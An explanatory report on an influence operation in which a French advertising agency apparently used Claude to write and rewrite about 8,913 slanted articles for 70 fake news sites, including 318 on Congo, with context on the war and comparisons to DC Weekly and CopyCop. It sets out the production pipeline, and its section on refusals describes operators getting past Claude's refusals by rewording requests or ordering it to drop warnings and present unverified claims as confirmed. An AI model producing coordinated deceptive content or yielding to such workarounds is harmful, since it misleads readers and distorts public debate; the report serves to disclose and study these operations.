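# The AI-written fake news network on the Democratic Republic of the Congo that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

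## Before mid-2025: the war in eastern Congo and the contest over it online

On 10 September 2026, the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to fill about 70 fake news websites. The sites posed as independent local newsrooms and targeted readers on six continents. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of the Congo typically supported the Congolese government's position, especially on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. Most of the network's articles drew little visible response from real readers. Anthropic could not confirm which customers had commissioned them and found no evidence that any government had directed the work.

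Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then write, translate or summarise text, or produce code, on instruction. It sells them under the name Claude, both as a chatbot and as a service that a customer's own software can call automatically, so a firm can generate a thousand articles without typing each request. The company's rules forbid customers to run networks of fake accounts, and its Threat Intelligence team looks for people who break those rules.

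Almost everything publicly known about the network comes from Anthropic. The war its articles covered is much better documented, as are several older online campaigns over Congolese politics.

### The war and the mineral deals

The conflict has roots in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when Hutu extremists killed some 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi. Many of the killers fled across the border into eastern Congo. A militia linked to them, the FDLR (Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda), still fights there. It is one of more than 100 armed groups operating in the east, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Congo's rebel violence rages on* (2026).

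The most powerful armed group in eastern Congo is M23, which began in 2012 as a mutiny of mostly Tutsi soldiers in the Congolese army. Its name refers to a peace deal of 23 March 2009 that the mutineers accused the government of breaking. They held Goma, the region's largest city, for some days in November 2012, lost the war a year later, and took up arms again at the end of 2021. In January and February 2025 they seized Goma and then Bukavu, the capitals of North and South Kivu provinces. Thousands of people died in that offensive, according to The Jordan Times' *M23, DR Congo sign new peace roadmap in Doha*.

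The central dispute is how far Rwanda controls the rebellion. The UN Group of Experts, which investigates the conflict for the Security Council, estimated in mid-2024 that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were fighting alongside M23. A year later it concluded that Rwanda exercised command and control over the group. The Rwandan government denies backing M23. It says it is protecting itself from Hutu militias in Congo, and it accuses Congo of sheltering them. That accusation has some support, since the UN experts have also documented cooperation between the Congolese army and one of these militias, the FDLR, but it does not rebut the evidence about Rwandan troops.

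The dispute is also about minerals. The Kivus hold gold, tin and coltan, the ore of a metal used in electronic capacitors. M23 captured the coltan mines around the town of Rubaya in 2024, and the UN experts estimated that it then raised at least $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, denied in a CNN interview that he profits from the region's minerals and said that South Africa and his European critics gain the most. *The Kagame regime has maintained its disinformation habit*, by the investigative journalism network Forbidden Stories, describes how accounts that support him spread this kind of argument widely on X.

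In Washington, the United States mediated between Congo and Rwanda, which signed a peace agreement on 27 June 2025. In Doha, Qatar mediated between Congo and M23, which signed a declaration of principles in July 2025, a deal on monitoring an eventual ceasefire in October, and a framework for a full peace agreement in November. The parties had signed two of the framework's eight protocols. The hardest problem was the order of the steps. Congo demanded that Rwandan troops leave, while Rwanda's position, as reported in allAfrica's *DR Congo and M23 Rebels Sign Framework for Peace in Qatar*, was that they could leave once the FDLR was gone.

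Since early 2025 the Congolese president, Félix Tshisekedi, had been offering the United States access to minerals in return for help against the rebels. On 4 December 2025 he and Kagame formally signed the peace accords in Washington. According to *Thorny issues risk jeopardising the US-brokered peace deal*, by the Belgian research institute IPIS, Congo and the United States signed a Strategic Partnership Agreement and a memorandum on security the same day, and Rwanda signed its own economic framework with the United States. The two African governments also signed a plan for regional economic integration. American companies gained access to Congo's critical minerals, which the Trump administration wants as an alternative to Chinese supply. Christian Moleka, a Congolese political analyst, told the Associated Press that the deal had benefited the United States but had so far done little for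 peace.

M23, which was not a party to the Washington accords, took the city of Uvira on 10 December 2025, six days after the ceremony. It withdrew under American pressure. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Neema (2026) cited the withdrawal as proof that Washington had real leverage over the parties. Thirteen months after the Doha track was launched, the parties had carried out less than a fifth of their commitments, according to an African peace-agreement monitor that Deutsche Welle cited in allAfrica's *Les promesses déçues du processus de paix de Doha* (2026). In early December 2026 the peace process was still largely unimplemented, and the rebels, led since October by Congo's former president Joseph Kabila, were advancing on Uvira again.

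### How news travels in Congo

Most Congolese hear the news before they read it, and radio reaches villages that have neither mains electricity nor mobile data. Stations broadcast in Lingala, Swahili, Tshiluba and Kikongo as well as French. The UN peacekeeping mission and a Swiss foundation set up the best-known station, Radio Okapi, in 2002. DataReportal, which compiles national digital statistics, put the number of internet users at about 28 million at the start of 2024, a little over a quarter of the population. The share has very likely grown since, though probably not to a majority.

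WhatsApp and Facebook matter most among people who are online. A story on WhatsApp often arrives as a voice note or a screenshot, without the information a recipient would need to judge its source. X has far fewer users in Congo, but politicians, journalists, activists and Congolese abroad argue there, and foreign diplomats and reporters read them. Online news outlets are numerous and mostly small. Many of their journalists earn very little, and some accept money from the people they write about, a practice that Congolese call *coupage*, so a client who wants to place a message in the Congolese press may not need a fake newsroom.

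Seventy websites with matching X accounts were therefore unlikely to reach a farmer in South Kivu, but they might reach a journalist in Kinshasa or somebody searching the web in Paris, and a claim could spread from there to radio or WhatsApp. Opinion abroad also had practical value in this war, because Congo wanted Washington to put pressure on Rwanda, and Rwanda wanted to avoid it. By November 2026 the United States had imposed sanctions on the Rwandan defence ministry over its alleged ties to M23, as AFP reported in New Vision's *DR Congo armed rebellion advances in eastern offensive* (2026).

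Amateurs could also produce false stories about the war. Researchers at GNET, an academic network that studies extremism and technology, describe hate speech, rumours and invented news on social media in the east. They also describe armed groups recruiting on the platforms and fake accounts amplifying radical content. *The Humanitarian Space on Social Media* (2025), Insecurity Insight's study of online hostility towards aid agencies, found that harmful stories in Congo grow out of real anger about corruption, dependency and decades of unmet needs, as well as from manipulation. People believe that an aid agency is after the minerals because outsiders have come for the minerals before. Anyone trying to manipulate opinion on the war therefore has an audience with good reasons to be suspicious.

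### Earlier campaigns

An *influence operation* is an effort to sway public opinion by deception, usually while hiding who is behind it. *Influence-as-a-service* means that a private firm runs such operations for paying clients, which lets the clients deny involvement and leaves the firm free to work for opposing causes. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, a phrase Facebook popularised, means that accounts or sites pose as independent while one operator runs them together. The term refers to conduct, so a network of fake accounts that posted only true statements would still qualify. *Attribution* means identifying who ran an operation, which can be settled even if it is unclear who paid or who gained. An *indicator* is a technical trace, such as a domain or an account name, that lets other investigators find the same operation.

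Congolese politicians and businessmen were the subjects of such campaigns well before language models could write a passable news story. On 6 August 2020 Facebook announced that it had removed 66 user accounts, 63 pages, five groups and 25 Instagram accounts linked to Honoré Mvula, a Congolese politician, and his organisation, the Force des Patriotes. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had come across the network while investigating COVID-19 disinformation in Africa. The network renamed existing pages, which kept the followers they had gathered under their old names. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Facebook pages rebranded to promote DRC politician* (2020) takes its title from this method.

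In July 2020 the anti-corruption group Global Witness and the Platform to Protect Whistleblowers in Africa (PPLAAF) published evidence that Dan Gertler, an Israeli mining magnate under American sanctions, had apparently used an international money-laundering network to evade them. Defamatory videos and posts then targeted both groups and their media partners, including Bloomberg and Le Monde. Global Witness later tentatively traced the campaign to a Congolese public-relations firm with links to the country's former president. The wider effort to discredit the findings included a legal complaint, which Global Witness calls spurious, that led to death sentences for two Congolese whistleblowers.

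AI-written propaganda was already circulating in the region a year before the LKM sites appeared, and it favoured Rwanda. In June 2024, shortly before Rwanda's presidential election, Morgan Wack, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University in South Carolina described a network of at least 464 X accounts that had posted more than 650,000 messages in support of Kagame's government. The operators used AI tools, including ChatGPT, to help produce the posts. Anyone can find copied messages by searching for the repeated sentence, but a chatbot can word the same talking point differently every time with almost no effort. This makes a network harder to detect, though the Clemson researchers found this one.

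Russian operators also seem to have taken an interest, though the evidence is thin. *Russia runs ChatGPT-powered propaganda farms to target Africa*, published by the Ukrainian state-run outlet United24 Media, summarises an OpenAI investigation of Rybar, a pro-Kremlin media team. Users had asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for election interference in Africa, and their prompts also covered an information campaign about Congo. This is a second-hand account of a plan, and it does not establish that anybody carried the plan out.

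The most recent and most detailed precedent also concerns Gertler. The US government had sanctioned him in 2017 over what it called "opaque and corrupt" mining and oil deals in Congo. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on a private Israeli arbitration between Gertler and two former investors. The arbitration had found no "compelling evidence" that certain payments to a late presidential aide were bribes, but it had not considered other payments that American authorities had already described as bribes. Over two days in mid-July, at least ten Congolese news sites nevertheless published articles claiming that the decision cleared him completely, three of them with identical wording. Global Witness' *Network of Bot-Like Accounts Supporting Sanctioned Mining Billionaire* (2025) reconstructs what happened next.

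On 16 July a group of 40 X accounts replied to a post by Carbone Beni, a Congolese activist, with similarly worded arguments against the sanctions. Later that day all 40 posted replies mocking Jimmy Kande, the director of PPLAAF, who had complained of a "digital army" distorting the facts. All the accounts were created in February 2025 and had posted on the same dates. None had an identifiable owner. Only one showed a recognisable face, and the picture came from a fashion brand's website. Further batches, created in March, April and July, behaved in much the same way.

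Global Witness also noted that the email address behind each of the 40 accounts began with the first two letters of the display name, but this is weaker evidence, because many real people's addresses do the same. The shared creation month and identical posting dates are much harder to explain by chance. Global Witness is not neutral, since it belongs to a coalition that campaigns against Gertler's deals and had itself been a target in 2020. Still, it published enough detail for others to check, and the case for coordination among the accounts is strong.

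The case for attribution is weak, as Global Witness acknowledged. Several of the news sites regularly ran articles favourable to Deo Kasongo, who reportedly handles communications for Gertler in Congo, but the group found no evidence that Kasongo was responsible for the accounts or the outlets. Gertler's spokesperson denied any media campaign and called the coverage an independent response to Bloomberg's story. Beni said his views were his own. Two of the outlets, AfricaNewsRDC and Scoop RDC, said they were independent media. Scoop RDC responded to the request for comment with an open letter, signed by people from 17 other Congolese outlets, that accused Global Witness of intimidation. None of the sites explained how they came to publish near-identical stories.

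Outside investigators can use posts, dates and profile pictures to show that accounts act together, but they usually can't identify the operator. The operator's name is in records held only by its suppliers, such as the platform, the web host or, by 2025, the company whose AI model wrote the text. Neither Global Witness nor Anthropic has connected the Gertler accounts with LKM Company.

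## Summer 2025: the websites, the accounts and the company behind them

The network started in mid-2025, when its operators registered domains from France for about 70 news sites over ten weeks, roughly one a day. Anthropic found that all the sites ran on the same infrastructure, and it traced the operation to LKM Company. The evidence that one operator ran the sites is good, and outsiders can check some of it, but they have to rely on Anthropic for the company's name.

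### Seventy newsrooms on one installation

A web address, or domain, typically costs ten or fifteen dollars a year, so 70 of them were a small expense. Domain sellers publish the date of each registration. They usually hide the buyer's name and address, partly because of European privacy law, but the buyer's country often stays visible. Anthropic does not say whether it linked the registrations to France using those records, the operators' internet connections or its own files. None of these would be conclusive, because a buyer can enter a false country or connect through a computer in another country.

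The dates are also weak evidence by themselves. People register millions of domains every month, so it would be easy to find 70 unrelated sites from the same ten weeks. The dates matter here because the sites also shared a *deployment*, meaning one running copy of a website's software.

A publisher with 70 sites can install its software once and point all 70 domains at it, which is easier than installing it 70 times. When a browser requests one of the domains, the software finds the matching outlet and sends back its logo, layout and articles. A reader in Brazil and a reader in Congo see what look like unrelated newspapers, while the operator maintains a single program and can add another newspaper by entering a new name and design. Anthropic says only that the sites sat "behind a single deployment", but they probably worked in roughly this way.

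A shared deployment is much better evidence that sites are connected than a shared server. Cheap hosting companies keep hundreds of customers' sites on one machine, so two sites with the same IP address may be unrelated. But whoever controls a deployment can change every site on it.

Anthropic connected all of these sites to one operator account. Many sites can share software for an innocent reason, since thousands of independent bloggers may use the same installation of a commercial blogging service, but each of those bloggers has a separate account. The network's sites also published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other that September, which independent editors would be unlikely to do.

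Investigators without access to such an identifier have to combine smaller clues. *Falsos Amigos*, a study by Graphika, an American firm that investigates online manipulation, covers 11 domains. Ten were active sites that posed as news outlets and republished material from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Graphika linked the domains through their hosting networks, security certificates and registration details. The sites also shared advertising codes and had similar designs and social media accounts. An advertising code is particularly useful because it determines who receives a site's advertising money, so a stranger has little reason to copy it. Anthropic mentions no shared certificates or advertising codes for the 70 sites. Its case for common control depends mostly on the deployment, supported by the registration dates and the sites' behaviour.

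### The fake readers and reporters

The operators gave each of the 70 outlets a matching account on X, which made the outlet look more like a real newspaper and let them post links under its name. They also created more than 250 accounts that posed as ordinary users and commented on the outlets' stories. The network had at least 320 accounts in all, with three to four commenters for every newspaper. The pro-Kagame network that the Clemson researchers described in 2024 was larger, but it had no comparable set of newspapers to promote.

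The operators created most of the commenting accounts in June and July 2025, while they were also setting up the websites. X displays the month in which each account joined, so a reader who checked the commenters under a story would have seen that most were new. Global Witness had looked at join dates a few weeks earlier, when it noticed that 40 accounts defending Dan Gertler all dated from February 2025.

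Older accounts are harder to spot as fake, and other operations have found ways to get them. The Congolese network that Facebook removed in 2020 renamed existing pages and so kept their followers. A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, which Anthropic disclosed on the same day as the LKM case, had a "warm-up" period in which its fake accounts behaved like real users before they were put to use. Anthropic does not describe the LKM network doing anything similar.

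Many of the commenters had AI-generated profile photos. One of the pro-Gertler accounts used a picture from a fashion brand's website, which an investigator could trace with an image search. A generated face has no original to find, so the investigator has to argue from flaws in the picture or from the account's behaviour. Anthropic does not explain how it identified the generated photos.

The operators signed the articles with the names of journalists who, according to Anthropic, did not exist. It is hard to prove that a person does not exist, but reporters leave more traces than most people, such as articles for earlier employers, a professional profile, and colleagues and sources who have met them. If the bylines on 70 newspapers led to nobody with such a history, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. The invented names hid the fact that Claude had written some of the articles from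 scratch and made others by rewriting the work of real journalists.

All this made each site look like a small local newsroom with its own staff. Congo has many small online outlets, so a reader in Kinshasa would not have found another one strange, even with unfamiliar reporters and a new account on X. The disguise would have been weaker in a French town where people know the name of the regional paper.

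Anthropic says LKM Company is an advertising agency, and such agencies know how to buy domains, build sites from a template, write for search engines and run accounts for clients. One could produce 70 fake newspapers without hiring anyone with unusual skills, especially with a language model doing the writing. That makes the attribution plausible, but it is not evidence for it, because thousands of other agencies have the same skills.

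### From the websites to LKM Company

To link a fake Congolese newspaper to a French company, Anthropic had to show that the sites were part of one network, that their operator was one of its customers, and that this customer was LKM Company. It published much more about the websites than about the customer.

Anthropic released the identifier of the websites' shared deployment and a sample of the outlets from different regions, with the domain and X account of each. It "defanged" the domains by adding brackets so that nobody opens them by accident, and said the full list was available separately. Hosting companies and social media platforms can search their own records for these indicators. Researchers with the list can also check when the domains were registered, look for archived copies of the pages and see whether the X accounts joined when Anthropic says they did.

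The connection between the websites and Claude is less clear. Anthropic writes that the deployment led its investigators to "a single operator account", which could mean the operator's account with a hosting company or with Anthropic. The second reading is more likely, since Anthropic says elsewhere in the case that it removed one account that had used Claude. Anthropic did not publish the data that connected the deployment with that account.

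Anthropic had good material for connecting the accounts to the websites. The operator's prompts asked for three or four links in each article to other pages on the same site, so the prompts may well have contained the sites' addresses. Anthropic could also have compared the text that Claude returned with the text on the sites. It made such comparisons in another case, in which people working for Russian state media used Claude to prepare their stories, and found one post that matched exactly. It reports no such test for LKM Company, although its count of published articles suggests that it examined the sites closely.

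Anthropic says it "traced" the operation to LKM Company, but it does not explain how it linked the account to the company or publish any evidence for the link. It also gives no level of confidence for this finding, although it uses "high confidence" for its findings about Russian state media and several Chinese AI laboratories.

A company like Anthropic normally has the name and email address a customer gave when signing up, the payment details, and a log of the internet addresses that requests came from. Anyone can type a firm's name into a form, but a bank card or paid invoice in the firm's name is harder to fake, and months of requests from the firm's own office would be harder still. Readers cannot tell which of these records Anthropic had. It may have had good reasons to withhold this, since these are customer records and a detailed account of how it identifies people would help the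 next operator avoid the same mistakes.

Even Anthropic's statement that it banned the "organization" behind the activity is ambiguous, because Anthropic also uses the word for a type of customer account. In a case about fake dating apps, for example, it says it banned a "fleet of throwaway organizations", which were plainly not all real firms.

The use of LKM Company's account doesn't prove that the company's managers approved the operation. An employee, a subcontractor or a client might have used it without the managers knowing what the text was for. A thief might also have used it. Anthropic's report includes a case in which criminals worked for about three weeks with a stolen key, the password that lets a program call an AI model. Theft is unlikely here because the operators had registered domains, built a publishing system and opened hundreds of accounts to go with it, a lot of preparation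 for an operation that relied on access the owner could cancel at any moment. It is harder to rule out a subcontractor or a client from the outside.

Two other cases in Anthropic's report are better documented. Anthropic linked the Malaysian platform to a technology company in Istanbul and quoted the operator's own documents, which advertised the product as "military-grade". In the Central African Republic case, it removed the account of a Russian-speaking propagandist. That investigation began with a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, whose work independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. For LKM Company, Anthropic quoted no documents and named no outside partner.

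The attribution is still probably correct. Anthropic had records that nobody outside the company has seen, it had no obvious reason to name one French agency rather than another, and it could have been sued for falsely accusing a named business. But these are reasons to trust Anthropic, and a reader who does not trust it has little other evidence for the attribution.

Anthropic could name anyone behind the 70 websites only because the operators had paid to use its models, which left their instructions on its servers. Running a model on their own machines would have been less convenient, but it would have kept those instructions private. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, found new evidence that the Russian influence network CopyCop does this. It uses versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta lets people download, without the usual safety restrictions. In that case,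 no AI company has an account to close or customer records to consult.

### The company's profile

Anthropic's account of the case gives LKM Company's name, trade and country, but not its address, website or registration number. The registration number would have been the most useful of these, because French businesses have a nine-digit identifier, called a SIREN, in a public register kept by Insee, the national statistics office.

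Without it, the name LKM does not reliably identify the company, since other French firms also use those letters. Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025), a certificate from that register, is for a beauty business called LKM in Clamart, just outside Paris. Another Insee certificate is for an LKM that sells mobile phones in Chaumont, in the north-east. Both started in July 2020. A third firm, LKM Participation, is listed in the register with legal activities as its main business. None of the three has advertising as its registered activity, and nothing connects any of them with the network. The agency that Anthropic means could also be registered under a name quite different from its trading name, as French law allows.

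Somebody who reads about the case and searches for "LKM" may well find a beautician or a phone shop. A registration number would have protected those businesses and made the accusation easier to test.

The press repeated the attribution without adding to it. *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, a story the Senegalese site PressAfrik took from the French broadcaster RFI, names LKM Company as the agency held responsible and notes that its clients remain unidentified. Batista (2026), writing for Brazilian readers in *Manipulação política antes das eleições?*, was more careful and noted that both the figures and the attribution came from Anthropic's own investigation. LKM Company has made no known public reply, and no known work by journalists or other researchers has independently confirmed its role.

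The Chinese case is an example of such confirmation. Graphika published its findings on the CGTN sites in August 2025. A French government agency then built on them and identified 13 sites, two more than Graphika had, according to Domino Theory's *France Identifies Network of Fake News Sites Managed by Chinese State Media*. The agency concluded that CGTN itself managed the sites. Their posting times matched CGTN's schedule to the minute, which people outside the broadcaster could observe.

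Researchers could run a similar check on the 70 websites, starting with Anthropic's list of domains. They could compare the sites' certificates, advertising codes and older hosting records with those of ordinary commercial sites, including any that a French advertising agency had built for itself or its customers. A match would be the first public evidence connecting the network to a particular company. Finding no match would prove little, because a careful agency would have kept its own website separate from the fake ones.

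## How Claude was used to write and rewrite the articles

Claude wrote some of the articles for the network's seventy newspapers from scratch and made others by rewriting real journalists' stories to give them a political slant for readers in a particular country. Anthropic does not say how many it produced each way.

Rewriting existing articles was probably more useful to the network than writing new ones. Claude cannot phone a minister or visit a mine, so an article it writes from scratch can contain only what is in the prompt, what it learned in training or finds online, and what it makes up. A reporter's story already has names, quotations and checked facts, and a rewrite keeps most of them. Anthropic calls the network's stories "fabricated" but does not say how many contained false statements, and a slanted rewrite can mislead people without containing any.

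### From prompt to web page

The operators demanded a fixed JSON structure in every prompt so that a program could reliably find the parts of each reply to publish. Without a fixed structure, a chatbot's reply may open with a friendly sentence, and the headline may be in bold, in quotation marks or missing, which a person can easily handle but a program can't handle reliably. JSON is a plain-text format that stores information in labelled fields. A news article might have fields for the headline, summary and main text. The publishing program looks up each label and copies the contents to the right place on the page. If a field is missing, the program can detect the error and request the article again.

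The prompts also required exact character limits and HTML, the code that marks headings, paragraphs and links for a browser to display. Anthropic doesn't say which parts of an article had limits. Headlines probably did, because space for them on a page is limited and Google cuts off long ones in its search results. An article that meets all these requirements can go online without further editing.

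The rest of the process is partly guesswork, but a program probably took a source story, added instructions for one outlet's language and politics, sent both to Claude, and published the answer under an invented reporter's name. A person or another program had to choose the source stories, and Anthropic does not explain how. Anthropic describes a similar program in another case, where an operator in Bangladesh asked Claude for fake news in batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator.

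Each article had to contain three or four links to the site's own pages, probably to make the site more visible in search engines. Anthropic says the operators designed the articles to raise the sites' "authority rankings" on search engines. Search engines discover pages by following links, and they treat a link to a page as a sign that the page matters. If all the links went to other articles, each article would have received three or four links on average, so a search engine that found one article could soon find most of the others. Links between articles on the same subject also help search engines identify what a site covers.

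These links could raise a page's ranking only to a limited extent, because the operators made all of them. Links from other, well-regarded websites help far more, and a newspaper started a few weeks earlier would have had few of those. Anthropic does not report how high any of the sites ranked.

Rewording the stories also helped with search. Search engines usually show only one of several identical pages, so they will generally show the original article instead of a new site's word-for-word copy. A reworded article has a better chance of appearing as a separate result.

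### The three manipulation tactics

Anthropic found that the operators repeatedly rewrote the same story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. They also added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories into unrelated regions without their original context. An invented news item shows how this works:

> Inspectors closed the bridge at Velmont on Tuesday after finding cracks in two of its supports. Repairs will take six weeks. Drivers face a 12-kilometre detour.

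A site for opponents of the government might publish this version:

> Velmont has lost its bridge for six weeks, and drivers are paying for years of government cuts with a 12-kilometre detour.

A site for the government's supporters might have this one:

> Government inspectors acted quickly to protect drivers in Velmont, where the previous administration had let a vital bridge decay.

The two rewrites blame opposing political sides, one citing budget cuts and the other a previous administration, though the original item mentions neither. The bridge, the cracks and the repairs are real in both. A site on another continent could use the story in a local argument about a foreign building contract, under a headline about crumbling European bridges. Its readers would find the story hard to check if it left out the town and the date, and the people of Velmont, who know what happened, would probably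 never see it.

Partisan editors did all this long before language models, but they needed a writer who knew the language and the local politics for each extra version. Claude can produce another version from one more automated request with different instructions.

Rewording one message many times without changing its slant may also help to persuade people, because repetition makes a claim seem truer. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. Older campaigns exploited it by repeatedly posting a single human-written message, according to *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. But the effect can only work on people who see the message more than once, and few people seem to have read the LKM network's articles.

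### How much work Claude saved

The network published 8,913 articles on 70 sites, or about 127 per site. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If the sites started publishing in July 2025 and stopped when Anthropic banned the account, they were active for five to 14 months, and each published an average of two to six articles a week, which one reporter could have written.

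If a practised writer needs an hour to rewrite a story, the full output of the 70 sites, in about 20 languages, would take 8,913 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. To finish in the time available, the operators would have needed between five and 13 full-time writers, or probably a larger number of part-time ones, since few writers can work in several languages. At Anthropic's 2025 prices for Sonnet, its mid-priced model, a typical article would have cost around four cents and the full set a few hundred dollars. These are rough estimates, but the gap between the human labour required and the price of using Sonnet is so large that better estimates would hardly change the conclusion.

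Russia's Internet Research Agency, which interfered in the 2016 American election, is a common point of comparison. Its team of 400 people produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The LKM network published roughly 150 to 400 articles a week. The comparison exaggerates how much labor Claude saved, because the agency's staff also ran fake personas and many of their pieces were comments or memes, which take less time than an article. The LKM operators also still had plenty of other work to do, including building the publishing system and setting up more than 300 accounts on X.

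### What AI added to DC Weekly and CopyCop

Better evidence on what a language model adds comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after its operators adopted AI in September 2023. Three of the four researchers also described the pro-Kagame network on X in 2024.

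Researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. At first the site's operators copied stories almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hard-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From 20 September they used a language model to reword stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because web searches suddenly stopped finding the site's sentences elsewhere. One article published that day also contained a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

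After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The operators had slowed down in the two months before the change, so the researchers compared the new rate with the busier period before those months to avoid exaggerating the increase.

The site also seemed to cover more subjects. For each article, the researchers estimated the share *p* of each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though Wack and colleagues describe it as almost double. Entropy also measures only the mixture within each article, so a site with one story only about football and another only about war would score zero. The wider range of sources is more convincing evidence that the site's coverage broadened.

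Finally, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods made people more likely to agree with the claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. People found the site about equally credible in both periods.

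This is a fairly demanding test of the AI text, because professional partisan writers wrote most of the older articles. It shows less about how much labour the AI saved, since copying and pasting had already taken the operators almost no effort. The model gave them new wording that a search would not match, and it let them put their own slant on stories from more ordinary outlets. Notes that the model left in some articles show that it had been instructed to add this slant. In one, it described the article as critical of American support for the war in Ukraine and cynical about NATO. Other notes contained scores for the importance of source stories, so the operators probably also used AI to help decide what to publish.

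The study covers one site, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else could also have changed when the operators adopted AI. DC Weekly's best-known successes came from a few carefully invented stories, not from its rewritten news. One was a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which members of the US Congress repeated. The rewritten articles mostly made the site look like a real news outlet, which made the invented stories more believable.

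After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, more fake American newspapers appeared using the same methods. Such sites belong to the CopyCop network, which published more than 19,000 articles a month in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. At that rate, CopyCop would have matched the LKM network's entire known output in about two weeks.

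Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 new sites in 2025 and concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence. Most of the sites mainly publish rewritten press articles. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had so far carried CopyCop's invented stories or appeared in social media posts.

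The sites can become dangerous later. *La désinformation assistée par IA ?* (Deschamps, 2026) describes a fake copy of the French news site France-Soir that published an article in February 2026 linking President Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, attributed the operation to Russia with very high confidence and said that CopyCop had supported it. Accounts on X that had very probably been paid spread the story, which then drew about 1.1 million views.

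CopyCop's operators ran modified Llama models on their own servers, which seems to have lowered the quality of their output. On several sites they published the model's replies by mistake. One reply was a message that the source text was unclear, with a request for more information about the required JSON. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's safety restrictions can also make it worse at following instructions. But the models it identified were small and dated from 2024, so the operators could probably solve much of this problem by switching to a newer model.

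### The same methods for advertising income

Most people who run AI-written news sites seem to want advertising money. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French technology site Next, tracks French-language sites whose articles come mostly from AI. According to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), Next knew of 1,000 such sites in January 2025 and nearly 20,000 in November 2026. Next's team identifies them by eye and could make mistakes, but Wikipedia volunteers who checked a list of more than 800 found none wrongly included.

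*Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) describes two main ways to earn money from such a site. The owner can link to other websites whose owners want a higher search ranking, or show advertisements to people who arrive through Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles. Advertising can earn a lot. Manach told Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, that two publishers had made more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site.

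The sites Manach studied use much the same production methods as the LKM network. He found that their owners paraphrase real journalists' articles to avoid accusations of duplicating content, and that many of the bylined authors do not exist. He saw one writer publish 500 articles a day, including several versions of the same story to make a recommendation more likely. Acrimed's *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA* reports that another site copied up to 6,000 articles a day. At that rate, it could have produced the LKM network's 8,913 articles in a day and a half.

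GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), a press release by the French online publishers' association and its partners, reports that 232 of these sites had 23 million visitors in April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population. More than 60% of the traffic came from Google, which explains why anyone running a fake newspaper would care so much about links and headline lengths.

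The search-friendly format requested in the LKM network's prompts is poor evidence of a political purpose, because somebody who only wanted advertising income would have asked for much the same thing. Even the opposite political slants could attract clicks from different groups of readers. The 250 fake commenters are harder to explain as a way to earn advertising income. Anthropic does not say whether the 70 sites carried advertisements or sold links.

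### No recorded refusals

Anthropic records no refusal by Claude in the LKM case, although it does in several others. In the Central African Republic case, the user wanted to provoke the security forces into acting against real people, and Claude refused to name those people as militants. The user switched to claims from anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a made-up dossier as material for political defamation and refused some requests, so the operator negotiated milder wording to keep the work going. When Claude warned a user working for Russian state media that some claims were unverified, the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

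Claude may also have refused some of the LKM operators' requests without Anthropic mentioning it. But most of the requests were probably hard to tell from ordinary editing. A real newspaper might well ask for a shorter version of a story, in Portuguese, for conservative readers, with four links to earlier coverage. If the operators sent each request separately, as automated systems usually do, Claude would have seen the version for one audience but not the opposite version for another. It also had no way to check whether the newspaper had any journalists. Anthropic could notice the problem more easily because it could look at thousands of requests from the same account together and compare them with what appeared online.

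## The articles on Congo and Rwanda, and the question of who paid

The network's 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of the Congo typically supported the Congolese government. Anthropic suspects that they served one or more customers with a stake in the conflict. The network probably had a paying client, but the published evidence is circumstantial and fits several kinds of client.

### What the articles said

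Anthropic summarises the articles in one sentence, without quoting any of them or saying what languages they were in. Its use of "typically" implies exceptions, but it doesn't say whether any of the articles took Rwanda's side.

At the time, the Congolese government said that Rwanda had invaded, that M23 was a Rwandan proxy and that Rwandan troops had to leave. It wanted American investment in its mines, and in July 2025 it signed a preliminary agreement with KoBold Metals, an American company interested in the lithium at Manono, in the south-east. It strongly objected to a 2024 memorandum on raw materials between the European Union and Rwanda, because it accuses Rwanda of exporting minerals smuggled out of Congo.

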